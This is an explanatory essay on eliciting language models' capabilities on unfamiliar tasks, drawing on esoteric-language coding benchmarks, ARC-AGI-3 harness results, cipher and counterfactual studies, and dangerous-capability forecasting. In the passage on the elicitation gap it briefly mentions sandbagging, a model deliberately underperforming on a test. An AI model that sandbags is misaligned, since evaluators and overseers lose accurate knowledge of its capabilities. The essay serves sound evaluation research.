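# Eliciting the capabilities of language models on unfamiliar tasks, and estimating the risks of their successors

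## Why unfamiliar tasks are a problem for testing language models

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show what it can do. It matters most for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers and governments test them for dangerous skills and then act on the scores. If a model fails to break into a computer network during a test, that is some evidence that it cannot. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities, which is hardest to judge when the task is unlike anything in the model's training.

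Programming in an obscure language is a harmless example of an unfamiliar task. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, which move a pointer along a tape of memory cells and change the numbers in them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems, some as easy as adding two integers, to solve in Brainfuck and four other languages that hardly anyone uses. The models had each language's documentation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on a very high reasoning setting, solved 2 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck (2.5%) and none in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solve all 80 in Python. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score stayed at 2.5% with three worked examples, and rose to 3.8% with eight attempts per problem and to 6.2% with up to five rounds of correction against real program output.

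This may be because GPT-5.4 lacks the skill to write working Brainfuck, or because the test failed to elicit a skill it has. Sharma and Chopra favored the first explanation for their results and wrote of "a real capability ceiling".

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested the same model on the same 80 problems. This time the model worked as a coding agent that could edit files, run its programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. It solved 79 problems in Brainfuck and all 80 in Whitespace. On Brainfuck, the strongest agents mostly wrote and debugged Python programs that print Brainfuck, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the Brainfuck problems.

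Writing Python that writes Brainfuck is arguably a different skill from writing Brainfuck, and the difference matters in a study of reasoning. But someone assessing a risk cares mainly about whether the model can produce a working program, and the earlier test underestimated that ability by a wide margin. The error was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 0% on Brainfuck when prompted and only 5% with tools of the same kind. Nobody could have known from the prompted scores of 2.5% and 0% which model would reach 98.8% with tools.

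### How a model gets its skills, and how testers reach them

A language model is first trained to predict text. Training software shows it an enormous collection of documents and adjusts its billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. Skills such as programming develop because they help with this prediction; nobody writes them in. The tasks a model practises therefore depend on its training distribution, which is the range of texts and tasks in its training and how often each appears. Sharma and Chopra could not inspect the training data of closed models, so they counted public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy and found 684,596 labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 125 labelled Whitespace. A task is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if its content, form or required output was rare or absent in training.

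Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. The developer has the model imitate good answers, or sets it tasks and rewards success. Rewards are easiest to give when a machine can check the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that training disproportionately favours skills that can be checked this way, such as coding. If the model picked up a skill from text but never practised it for reward, it may have the skill in some rough form and still not use it when a task calls for it.

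The simplest way to elicit a capability is a prompt, the text that a user or tester gives the model, perhaps with a few solved examples. For longer tasks, testers also need a harness, the software around the model that passes it tools, memory and instructions. Harnesses can change a score a great deal, though people tend to report them as an afterthought. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from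 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the public games are the easier ones, but the mechanism is plausible.

Harnesses can also add human skill to a model's score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand after studying some of the public games. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The paper concludes that scores obtained with such harnesses are a poor measure of general intelligence because they partly reflect the engineer's skill. *Schema* (2026), which tests its own harness on these games, concludes more generously that frontier models are able to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. Opus 4.6's score of zero on the second game is a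 reason to be careful about generalizing that claim, at least for models of early 2026.

Testers with access to a model's internal numbers can use a stronger tool, fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards. But fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as elicitation when it makes already reachable behaviour more reliable, and as creation when it brings previously unreachable behaviour within reach.

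Here, "capability" means what a model can do under a stated elicitation procedure and budget, leaving aside for now more formal accounts of what it means to have a skill. GPT-5.4's capability in Brainfuck is 2.5% under one procedure and 98.8% under another. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test obtained and the score that the best feasible elicitation would obtain. Since nobody knows what the best feasible elicitation is, testers can only establish a lower bound on the gap. For GPT-5.4 as Sharma and Chopra first prompted it, the gap is at least 96 points if tools count as elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, cites an earlier finding by the testing organisation METR that elicitation made a much larger difference than the choice of model version on certain agent tasks. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test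 or the people who trained it make it do so, can also cause a gap, but it isn't needed to explain the Brainfuck results.

### Why dangerous tasks are often unfamiliar

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds such work, used "evaluation" to mean the whole process, including the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities also assess what effect the skill would have in the world. CSIS defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

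Many of the tasks on such paths are rare in text. People publish a lot about web programming but very little about running an attack inside a classified network or recovering from a failed step in an advanced weapons laboratory. According to CSIS, safe tests cannot reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises, so testers have few realistic tasks for much the same reason that models have few examples.

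Developers make other tasks unfamiliar on purpose, as a safety measure. They may filter texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, or choose not to reward a model for practising cyberattacks. If the model then scores low on these tasks, the measure may have worked. But the model may still be able to assemble the skill from related knowledge when given tools and documents, much as GPT-5.4 used Python to write Brainfuck.

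Other tasks are unfamiliar because no one has ever done them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a new type of security vulnerability that humans have not discovered. Fine-tuning might draw out a model's knowledge of known vulnerabilities, but for unknown ones there are no examples to train on. Open Philanthropy's call also lists the rapid mastery of novel adversarial environments among the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and a test of that capability measures how well a model handles unfamiliarity itself.

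Some dangerous tasks are familiar to models. Attacking ordinary software is similar to tasks they are heavily trained on, and Open Philanthropy expects models to be better at AI research than at other kinds of research, partly because so much relevant training data exists. Other dangerous tasks are unfamiliar, but how many is an open question.

### Judging the model at hand and forecasting the next one

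Testers use evaluations in two ways, one of which relies much more on low scores than the other. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the steps of each.

To judge an existing model, the evaluators list the ways it could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe to test and stand in for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or adds protections. If it fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous capability. That inference is sound only if any model that can do the real task can also do the proxy, and if the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities well enough.

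How well evaluators need to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the risk they are assessing. For misuse, they have to get more out of the model than an attacker would. For a model acting on its own, they need to come close to the true limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify a claim to have done that. They show how far elicitation can fall short with a 2024 test of exploiting a common class of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time, but with a new harness the same model reached 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. Models have improved considerably since then. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, according to CSIS, that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

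Forecasting means estimating how a successor, a later and more capable model, will behave before anyone can test it. Waiting for the successor is risky because some of the harm could come before its release. Thieves could steal the model from an insecure developer, or it could cause damage during training or internal use. Evaluators therefore look for precursors, which are lesser skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They design proxy tasks for these precursors, test each new model on them, and call for a halt or stronger precautions when a model succeeds.

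The procedure depends on the precursor assumption, which is that the lesser skills will appear before the dangerous one, and early enough for somebody to notice and act. In some cases this is close to common sense, since a model will very likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that, in general, nobody can show that a given precursor is necessary or predict how long after it the dangerous skill will appear. The dangerous skill may follow so soon that it appears before the next round of tests. Both may also appear together, without warning, because of a common cause such as an improvement in training.

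Poor elicitation eats into the same interval. Suppose that progress runs along a single scale, that a model acquires the precursor at point *p* and the dangerous skill at point *d*, and that evaluators test at intervals of *t*. Suppose also that their methods only bring the precursor to light at *p + e*. In the worst case they see it one full interval after that, so a warning is certain to come in time only if

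*p + e + t < d*.

For a familiar precursor *e* may be near zero. For an unfamiliar one it could be large, and more frequent testing shrinks only *t*.

Scores on unfamiliar tasks can rise sharply from one generation of models to the next. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score on its semi-private games was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that only let it carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the rise came from new skill and how much from skill that the earlier models already had but did not show.

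### The argument in four steps

The worry about unfamiliar tasks and future models comes down to this:

1. Some of the tasks that matter for risk are far from what current models trained on.
2. On these tasks, a model's failure does not show that it lacks the skill.
3. Successors may need less help than current models to show a skill that they have.
4. So the scores of current models can understate what their successors will do.

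Barnett and Thiergart give a version of step 3 in their paper on the limits of evaluations. They suggest that future models may be trained specifically for agent tasks and so depend less on elaborate harnesses, but they call this prediction very uncertain.

In step 4, a better model scores higher for two reasons. It has learned more, and a skill that the earlier model already had, or nearly had, starts to appear without special effort from the tester. A forecaster who assumes that today's model lacks a skill because it fails the task will leave out the second source of improvement.

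## What it means for a task to be far from a model's training

The argument that today's scores understate what successor models will do starts from tasks that are far from a model's training. "Far" is a metaphor that statistics can define exactly, but the exact definition is of little use for a large language model, so most experiments rely on rougher ones.

In the textbook account, training data come from one probability distribution, *P*, and test questions come from another, *Q*. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure the gap by the total variation distance:

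TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

Here *A* can be any set of texts, and the formula uses the set whose probability differs most between the two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text can occur under both. Zhao and colleagues show that a model's expected error on the test is at most its training error, plus 2*B* times the distance, plus a term that shrinks as the training sample grows, where *B* is the largest error a model can make on a question.

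This bound is a ceiling on the error, so a large distance does not imply that the model will fail. The bound is also uninformative once the distance reaches one half, because it then allows an error of *B* or more, and no error can exceed *B*. Almost any test of a large model is past that point. Suppose that 1% of a model's training text is Python and that a test consists entirely of Python. If *A* is the set of Python texts, the distance is at least 0.99. For a test in a language that the model has never seen, the distance is 1. The distance is almost the same for a very familiar language and a new one because it compares proportions, and 1% of an enormous training set is still a lot of Python.

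A second difficulty is that a model's training distribution differs between stages of training. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage. A task is out-of-distribution for a stage if it was unlikely or absent in that stage's data, and out-of-distribution for the model if this is true of any stage that matters for the task. GPT-5.4 was probably trained on some Brainfuck during pretraining but probably not during reinforcement learning, since no developer has a commercial reason to include it there. Brainfuck would then be much further from the model's post-training data than from its pretraining data.

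Tasks can also be unfamiliar in quite different ways, and the evidence on each is different.

### Rare content

In the simplest case, a task is far from a model's training because little has been written about it. Brainfuck is one of the better-documented languages in Sharma and Chopra's set. GitHub has 86 projects labelled Befunge-98, whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid, and 11 labelled Shakespeare, whose programs read like the script of a play. Models that had only a prompt did much worse in the set's languages than in Python, and the problems cannot explain the gap because they are the same in every language.

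However, the design of these programming languages could explain why models do worse in them. The inventors made the languages awkward on purpose, and a human programmer would do worse in them too. Sharma and Chopra count this awkwardness as part of what makes the languages unfamiliar, but a risk assessor would want to distinguish awkwardness from unfamiliarity.

In the later experiment with coding agents, a language's awkwardness mattered more than its rarity. With tools, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem in Whitespace and 70% of those in Shakespeare, but only 15% in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has 16 times as many public projects as Whitespace and 184 times as many as Shakespeare. The smaller Haiku 4.5 solved 81% in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Brainfuck to bookkeeping, because the programmer has to remember what every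 memory cell holds and where the pointer is, with no names to help.

### Familiar skills under changed rules

A task can also be far from a model's training because it uses a well-practised skill under a slightly changed rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 tasks that models of the time did well on and changed one condition in each. The chess task swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. The programming task used a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

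One unfamiliar arithmetic task is adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In base 9, for instance, we carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100, where base 10 would give 89.

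A model might get this wrong because it ignored the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that has a different answer under the new rule. For arithmetic they asked which number comes next after a given one. These are GPT-4's scores in per cent, with 1,000 sums in each base:

| Base | Comprehension check | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, 16 worked examples |
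|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 passed most of the comprehension checks on base 9 but still got most of the sums wrong. The other tasks show the same pattern. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the output of programs, reasoning step by step, fell from 74% in ordinary Python to 25% in the altered version, although it passed 91% of the comprehension checks. Its accuracy at working out coordinates from compass directions fell from 98% to 9% when the compass was turned by 180 degrees, although it had a perfect score on the check.

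Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. They stress that the gap in arithmetic narrows with more examples but levels off before it closes. For elicitation, the narrowing matters at least as much. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88% without any change to the model. The examples may have taught GPT-4 something new or reminded it of something it had already learned, but either way, an evaluator who had stopped at the first prompt would have badly underestimated what it could do.

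The table also shows that a task can be "near" a model's training because its rule is common or because its rule is similar to the usual one. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but people use bases 8 and 16 far more often because they suit computers. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16, so for arithmetic, how common the rule was mattered more than how much it differed from the usual one. With guitar chords, the amount of change mattered too. GPT-4 generally got worse the further the strings were from standard tuning, although it did best on the popular "drop-D" variant.

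All these rules differ somewhat in difficulty, as Wu and colleagues admit. One could argue that base 11 is harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit. Ciphers make a cleaner comparison. In a shift cipher the writer replaces each letter by the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the reader counts back. Take the cipher text *bjy* and a shift of 13:

- *b* is letter 2. Counting back 13 gives −11, and adding 26 to wrap round the alphabet gives 15, which is *o*.
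- *j* is letter 10. Counting back 13 gives −3, which wraps round to 23, or *w*.
- *y* is letter 25. Counting back 13 gives 12, or *l*.

The word is "owl". The same procedure works for every shift from 1 to 25, and if anything small shifts are easier because they take less counting.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had GPT-4 decode 100 ordinary news sentences encoded with a shift cipher, at every shift. They told it which shift to use and showed it an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and at least half at 13. It scored below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. People use 1 to explain the cipher, 3 because Julius Caesar did, and 13 to hide spoilers on internet forums. It is hard to see how the difficulty of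 the task could explain why GPT-4 usually succeeded at shifts of 1 and 3 but almost always failed at 2.

These results are from 2023, and the pattern had weakened a great deal by 2024. That year McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to work through a problem in private before answering. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words in 76% of cases, and from the second letters, which people rarely do, in 3%. o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because GPT-4 had to answer straight away. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that decoding a cipher letter by letter made strong models of that period significantly more accurate, though still far from perfect. So GPT-4 could probably have made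 some of the gain seen in o1 with a better prompt.

Familiarity still affected o1's performance. o1 sorted words about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when McCoy and colleagues made the lists harder by using only words that start with *i*, it did substantially better on alphabetical order. Its accuracy on the second-letter acronyms was nearly perfect, but it used far more text to reach an answer than on the first-letter ones. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy can therefore miss that a task is unfamiliar when the model can compensate by generating more text.

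### Improbable answers

Even when a model knows the procedure, the correct answer may be something that nobody would normally write. McCoy and colleagues tested this with a common cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. They encoded sentences from the news, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and shuffled versions of the altered sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Although the decoding procedure was the same for every set, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

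Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. A system that looks for the most probable answer is in effect maximising

P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor is how well the answer fits the cipher text, and the second is how likely anyone is to write that answer at all. Suppose a model reads the letters imperfectly, so that *bjy* favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1. Suppose also that English favours "own" by 1,000 to 1 at the end of "Are they now building a bridge of their". The model will then prefer "own" by 50 to 1. If it had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for "own", and the habits of English would make no difference. McCoy and colleagues did put the sentence about the owl to GPT-4, and it answered "own". (They do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.)

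The less a model has learned of the task, the more the second factor influences its answers. GPT-4 could barely do the task at a shift of 10, and it tended to answer with famous lines. For one news sentence about a professor, it gave the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

o1 was better at this as well, but the slope remained. Its accuracy on ciphers ran from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Many of the outputs that matter in a risk assessment are ones that few people have written, so a pull towards the usual answer could hide part of a skill on exactly those tasks. On the other hand, an agent that can run code has an easy way out, which McCoy and colleagues themselves suggest: it can write a short program that does the counting, and the program has no preference for ordinary English.

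### Longer and newly combined steps

Some tasks consist of familiar steps in an unfamiliar number or order. Studying these cleanly requires knowing exactly what the model has practised, so Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks that use two operations on strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each exercise applies two operations in a row, and the model writes out the intermediate step before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning.

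Zhao and colleagues found that models were right 100% of the time on combinations of two operations that they had seen in training. When trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, the models gave a fully correct solution in 0.01% of cases. They scored zero if one of the two operations was itself new. Models that had practised on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

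The models failed in odd ways. When the combination missing from training was the alphabet shift applied twice, they wrote the correct intermediate step but almost always gave the wrong answer, even though two shifts of 13 return the original string. When they had practised the two operations in only one order and were tested on the other, they wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer every time, because the order does not affect the result.

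Zhao and colleagues call the apparent reasoning a "mirage". I put less weight on that than they do. A model that has seen only two operations has had very little reason to learn that operations can be combined freely, whereas a large language model has seen people combine millions of them. Zhao and colleagues did find similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same artificial data, but both models are small by current standards. They also found that the failure was easy to correct, because the model quickly learned new combinations when these made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples.

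Larger models do worse on longer tasks, especially when the tasks are also far from their training in other ways. GPT-4's accuracy in ordinary addition, working step by step, fell from 98% with two-digit numbers to 83% with four-digit ones. In base 16, it fell from 74% to 9%. Sharma and Chopra report that Liu and colleagues (2026) had frontier models judge whether nested mathematical functions were convex. The models scored close to the maximum of 1.0 with two layers of nesting and about 0.2 with a hundred. A model may therefore seem much further from completing a long dangerous task with one unfamiliar stage than from completing that stage alone.

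### Tasks with no human precedent

Finally, some tasks have no example of success in human writing. Suppose we ask a model to answer with one of two words, so that over many separate attempts it gives the first word 70% of the time. People write about chance, but no document records how this model's probabilities respond to its instructions. Similarly, we could ask a model how many pieces its own software has cut a sentence into. It can't do well by imitating what a person would write, because a person wouldn't know the answer.

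Barnett and Thiergart's example, finding a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered, is unprecedented in a weaker sense, because the result is new but the search may use methods that people have described at length. This matters for forecasting because a model may succeed by applying familiar methods for longer or more reliably if only the result is new, but it has less to build on if the procedure is new too.

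A task can also be close to a model's training even if nothing like it appears in human writing. During post-training, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, rather than on human writing, and rewards the successful ones. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were built to be new to every player, but they are no longer new to a model once its developer has trained it on similar games.

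### How researchers measure distance

Researchers with access to the training data can check how much a task overlaps with it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, the infinite-gram model. To predict the next word, this model finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the training data and looks at what followed it there. If a language model's probabilities rise and fall with those of the infinite-gram model, its answers stay close to the statistics of its training text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) applied the idea to Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. In translation, the larger models produced more word combinations that did not appear in the training data.

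A task can be well represented in a model's training data even when a search for its wording finds nothing, because the data may contain the same task in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded test questions and found that they were widespread, even though the developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In a controlled experiment, training on such rewordings raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat.

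Counting how often people mention a task, as McCoy and colleagues did for ciphers, comes closer to measuring how much practice a model has had at it, but the count misses texts that show the task without naming it. For instance, lists of numbers in ascending order are common, but few are labeled as examples of sorting.

Another approach is to use a language model to measure how probable a text is. McCoy and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2, to confirm that their three sets of sentences differed in probability. This measures how ordinary the answer is, but not how familiar the procedure is. GPT-4 decoded news sentences at a shift of 1 but could not decode the same sentences at a shift of 2, although their probability was the same.

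Researchers can tell exactly how far a task is from a model's training only when they control that training, as in the letter-string experiments. Models trained this way are very different from the ones evaluators worry about.

### Does "out-of-distribution" mean anything for a large model?

One could argue that it is hopeless to try to determine how far a task is from a frontier model's training. The training data are secret, so nobody outside the company can check whether they included the task. They are also so vast that they contain almost everything in some form; *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) remarks that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between what is inside and outside the distribution. And the data grow with every generation, so a task that was unfamiliar last year may no longer be.

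The secrecy of training data is the least serious of these problems. McCoy and colleagues had no inside knowledge of GPT-4's training data, but their counts from public text still predicted where it would struggle and where it would not, so the notion of a task being far from training isn't meaningless. In C4, a public web corpus, references to alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as references to reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

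For images, *OODBench* (2026) uses open models to estimate the overlap between closed models' training data and a set of unusual pictures. It estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least nine in ten open models. This is reasonable evidence about a closed model if its developer collected data in the same way, but weaker evidence if the developer bought or created special data.

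Training sets are so large that researchers can seldom show a task was absent from them, but they can often show that it was much rarer than a comparable task, which is enough for most of these experiments. Wu and colleagues concede that they can never be certain how rarely a model met their altered rules, and that the true gap for unseen conditions could be larger than the one they measured. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them.

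Comparisons of this kind also reveal differences between agents that familiar tests miss. On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real Python software, the six agents that Sharma and colleagues studied all scored between 73% and 80%. Averaged over four esoteric languages, the same agents' scores ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. Kimi K2.5 came last on those languages, although it was less than three points behind the best agent on SWE-Bench Verified.

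How far a task is from training depends on the model, so a claim that a task is unfamiliar needs a model's name and a date. Training data also grows from one model to the next, which makes forecasting harder. A successor may do better on a task simply because its developer added that task to the training data. The task is then closer to the successor's training, and the improvement is little evidence of how the successor will handle other unfamiliar tasks.

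Sharma and Chopra chose their languages partly because training on them would make no commercial sense. But developers have good reasons to teach models to find software flaws or plan laboratory work, so for those skills a forecaster needs to estimate what the next model will be trained on as well as how well it will generalise.

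## What it means for a model to have a skill it does not show

GPT-5.4 solved 2 of 80 Brainfuck problems from a prompt and 79 with tools. Whether it already had the skill in the first test depends on what we mean by having a skill. On the behavioural account, a capability is whatever a model does when asked. On the conditional account, it is what the model would reliably do if it were trying. On the relative account, there are only scores under stated procedures and budgets, and "the model's capability" is shorthand for one of them.

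### What a model does when asked

Most people read benchmark scores according to the behavioural account. It doesn't require the evaluator to speculate about anything hidden, and it suits a product that only ever gets plain requests from the public, since its answers to those requests are what matter.

The crudest test of whether a model has a skill is to ask it one question and mark the answer. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call this the naive protocol. Among other objections, they argue that a single success may be luck. They imagine a program that picks each piece of text at random. It has some chance of producing any answer that a language model has ever given, but nobody would credit it with a language model's skills. A single failure can also be an accident, caused for example by ambiguous wording or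 a mistake in reading the answer off the output. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items.

Averaging over many items reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help when the test conditions lower the model's performance on every item. For example, GPT-5.4's low Brainfuck score looked stable because worked examples didn't change it, but giving the model tools did.

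A model can also succeed consistently on a test without having the skill being tested. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing the addition. More realistically, a model may have memorised the test answers. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset of causes and effects, so a high score on it would be weak evidence of causal reasoning.

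### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

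A language model computes a probability for every possible continuation, so researchers can examine more than the answer it gives. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used these probabilities to study task demands, which are challenges in a test that are unrelated to the skill it is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

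They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), all without post-training. In the demanding version of the grammar test, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, for example "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding version, they only checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. For analogies, they either had the model write the missing digits in a pattern or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers.

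Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the difference was larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia family of models mostly didn't show this relationship. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding tests detected both abilities earlier, so the point at which a skill seems to emerge depends partly on the test.

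Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran similar grammar tests in 101 languages on six families of models, some of them much newer. Without post-training, Llama 3 8B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 81% of pairs, but picked it only 55% of the time when asked, barely better than guessing. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 86% and 84%. After post-training, Gemma 4 did better when asked (82%) than when judged by its probabilities (76%). So asking a stronger model directly may barely lower its score, and probabilities aren't always the better guide to what a model knows.

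A model that performs poorly in a language may simply lack the skill. In the languages with the least text on the web, the largest models without post-training scored only 62% to 69% even when measured by probability, where guessing gives 50%. Chen and Jumelet conclude that the models have little knowledge of these languages to uncover. They recovered some by putting a short introductory sentence in the same language before each test sentence. This helped most in the rare languages, but the average gain for these models across all languages was only about two points.

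*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) found both situations in very small models. A model with 0.6 billion parameters always called a tool, even when it shouldn't have. But its probabilities distinguished well between cases where it should call the tool and cases where it shouldn't, and the researchers recovered most of the correct refusals by setting a threshold on them. On another task, the probabilities of a model of that size were barely better than chance, so no threshold could have helped.

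A weakness of the distinction is that somebody has to decide what belongs to the competence and what is only an obstacle to showing it. Linguists disagree about this. Some credit language models with formal competence in language but not functional competence, as *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, while *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that such verdicts rest on the critics' own theories of what language is. The choice has practical consequences for dangerous skills. Picking the working attack program out of two is easier than writing one, but an attacker needs a model that can write it. Similarly, having to keep track of a long plan may be an irrelevant burden when testing chemistry knowledge, but most of the skill when testing whether a model can run a laboratory.

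### A skill that prompts could not reach

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found a model with a skill it did not show. They trained small image generators on 32-by-32-pixel images, each containing one circle. The prompt was a short list of numbers that specified the circle's colour and size. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then asked for a small blue circle, which the model could draw only if it had learned to vary colour and size separately.

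They asked at many points during training, in three ways:

- With a plain prompt, they entered the usual numbers for "small" and "blue".
- With "overprompting", they exaggerated the colour, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).
- With an intervention inside the model, they added the component for "blue" directly to the numbers that the model computes as it works.

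None of the methods worked before about 6,000 training steps. From then on, overprompting and the internal intervention worked in all five runs. Plain prompts succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps in some runs, and never in the others.

To find out what changed between the two points, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions. Those versions then responded to plain prompts from about the point when the interventions began to work. The model could apparently already draw small blue circles by then, and afterwards it mostly learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

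They found something similar with photographs of faces. The training images included no women with hats, and plain prompts for them still failed after 2 million training steps, but interventions inside the model produced such images.

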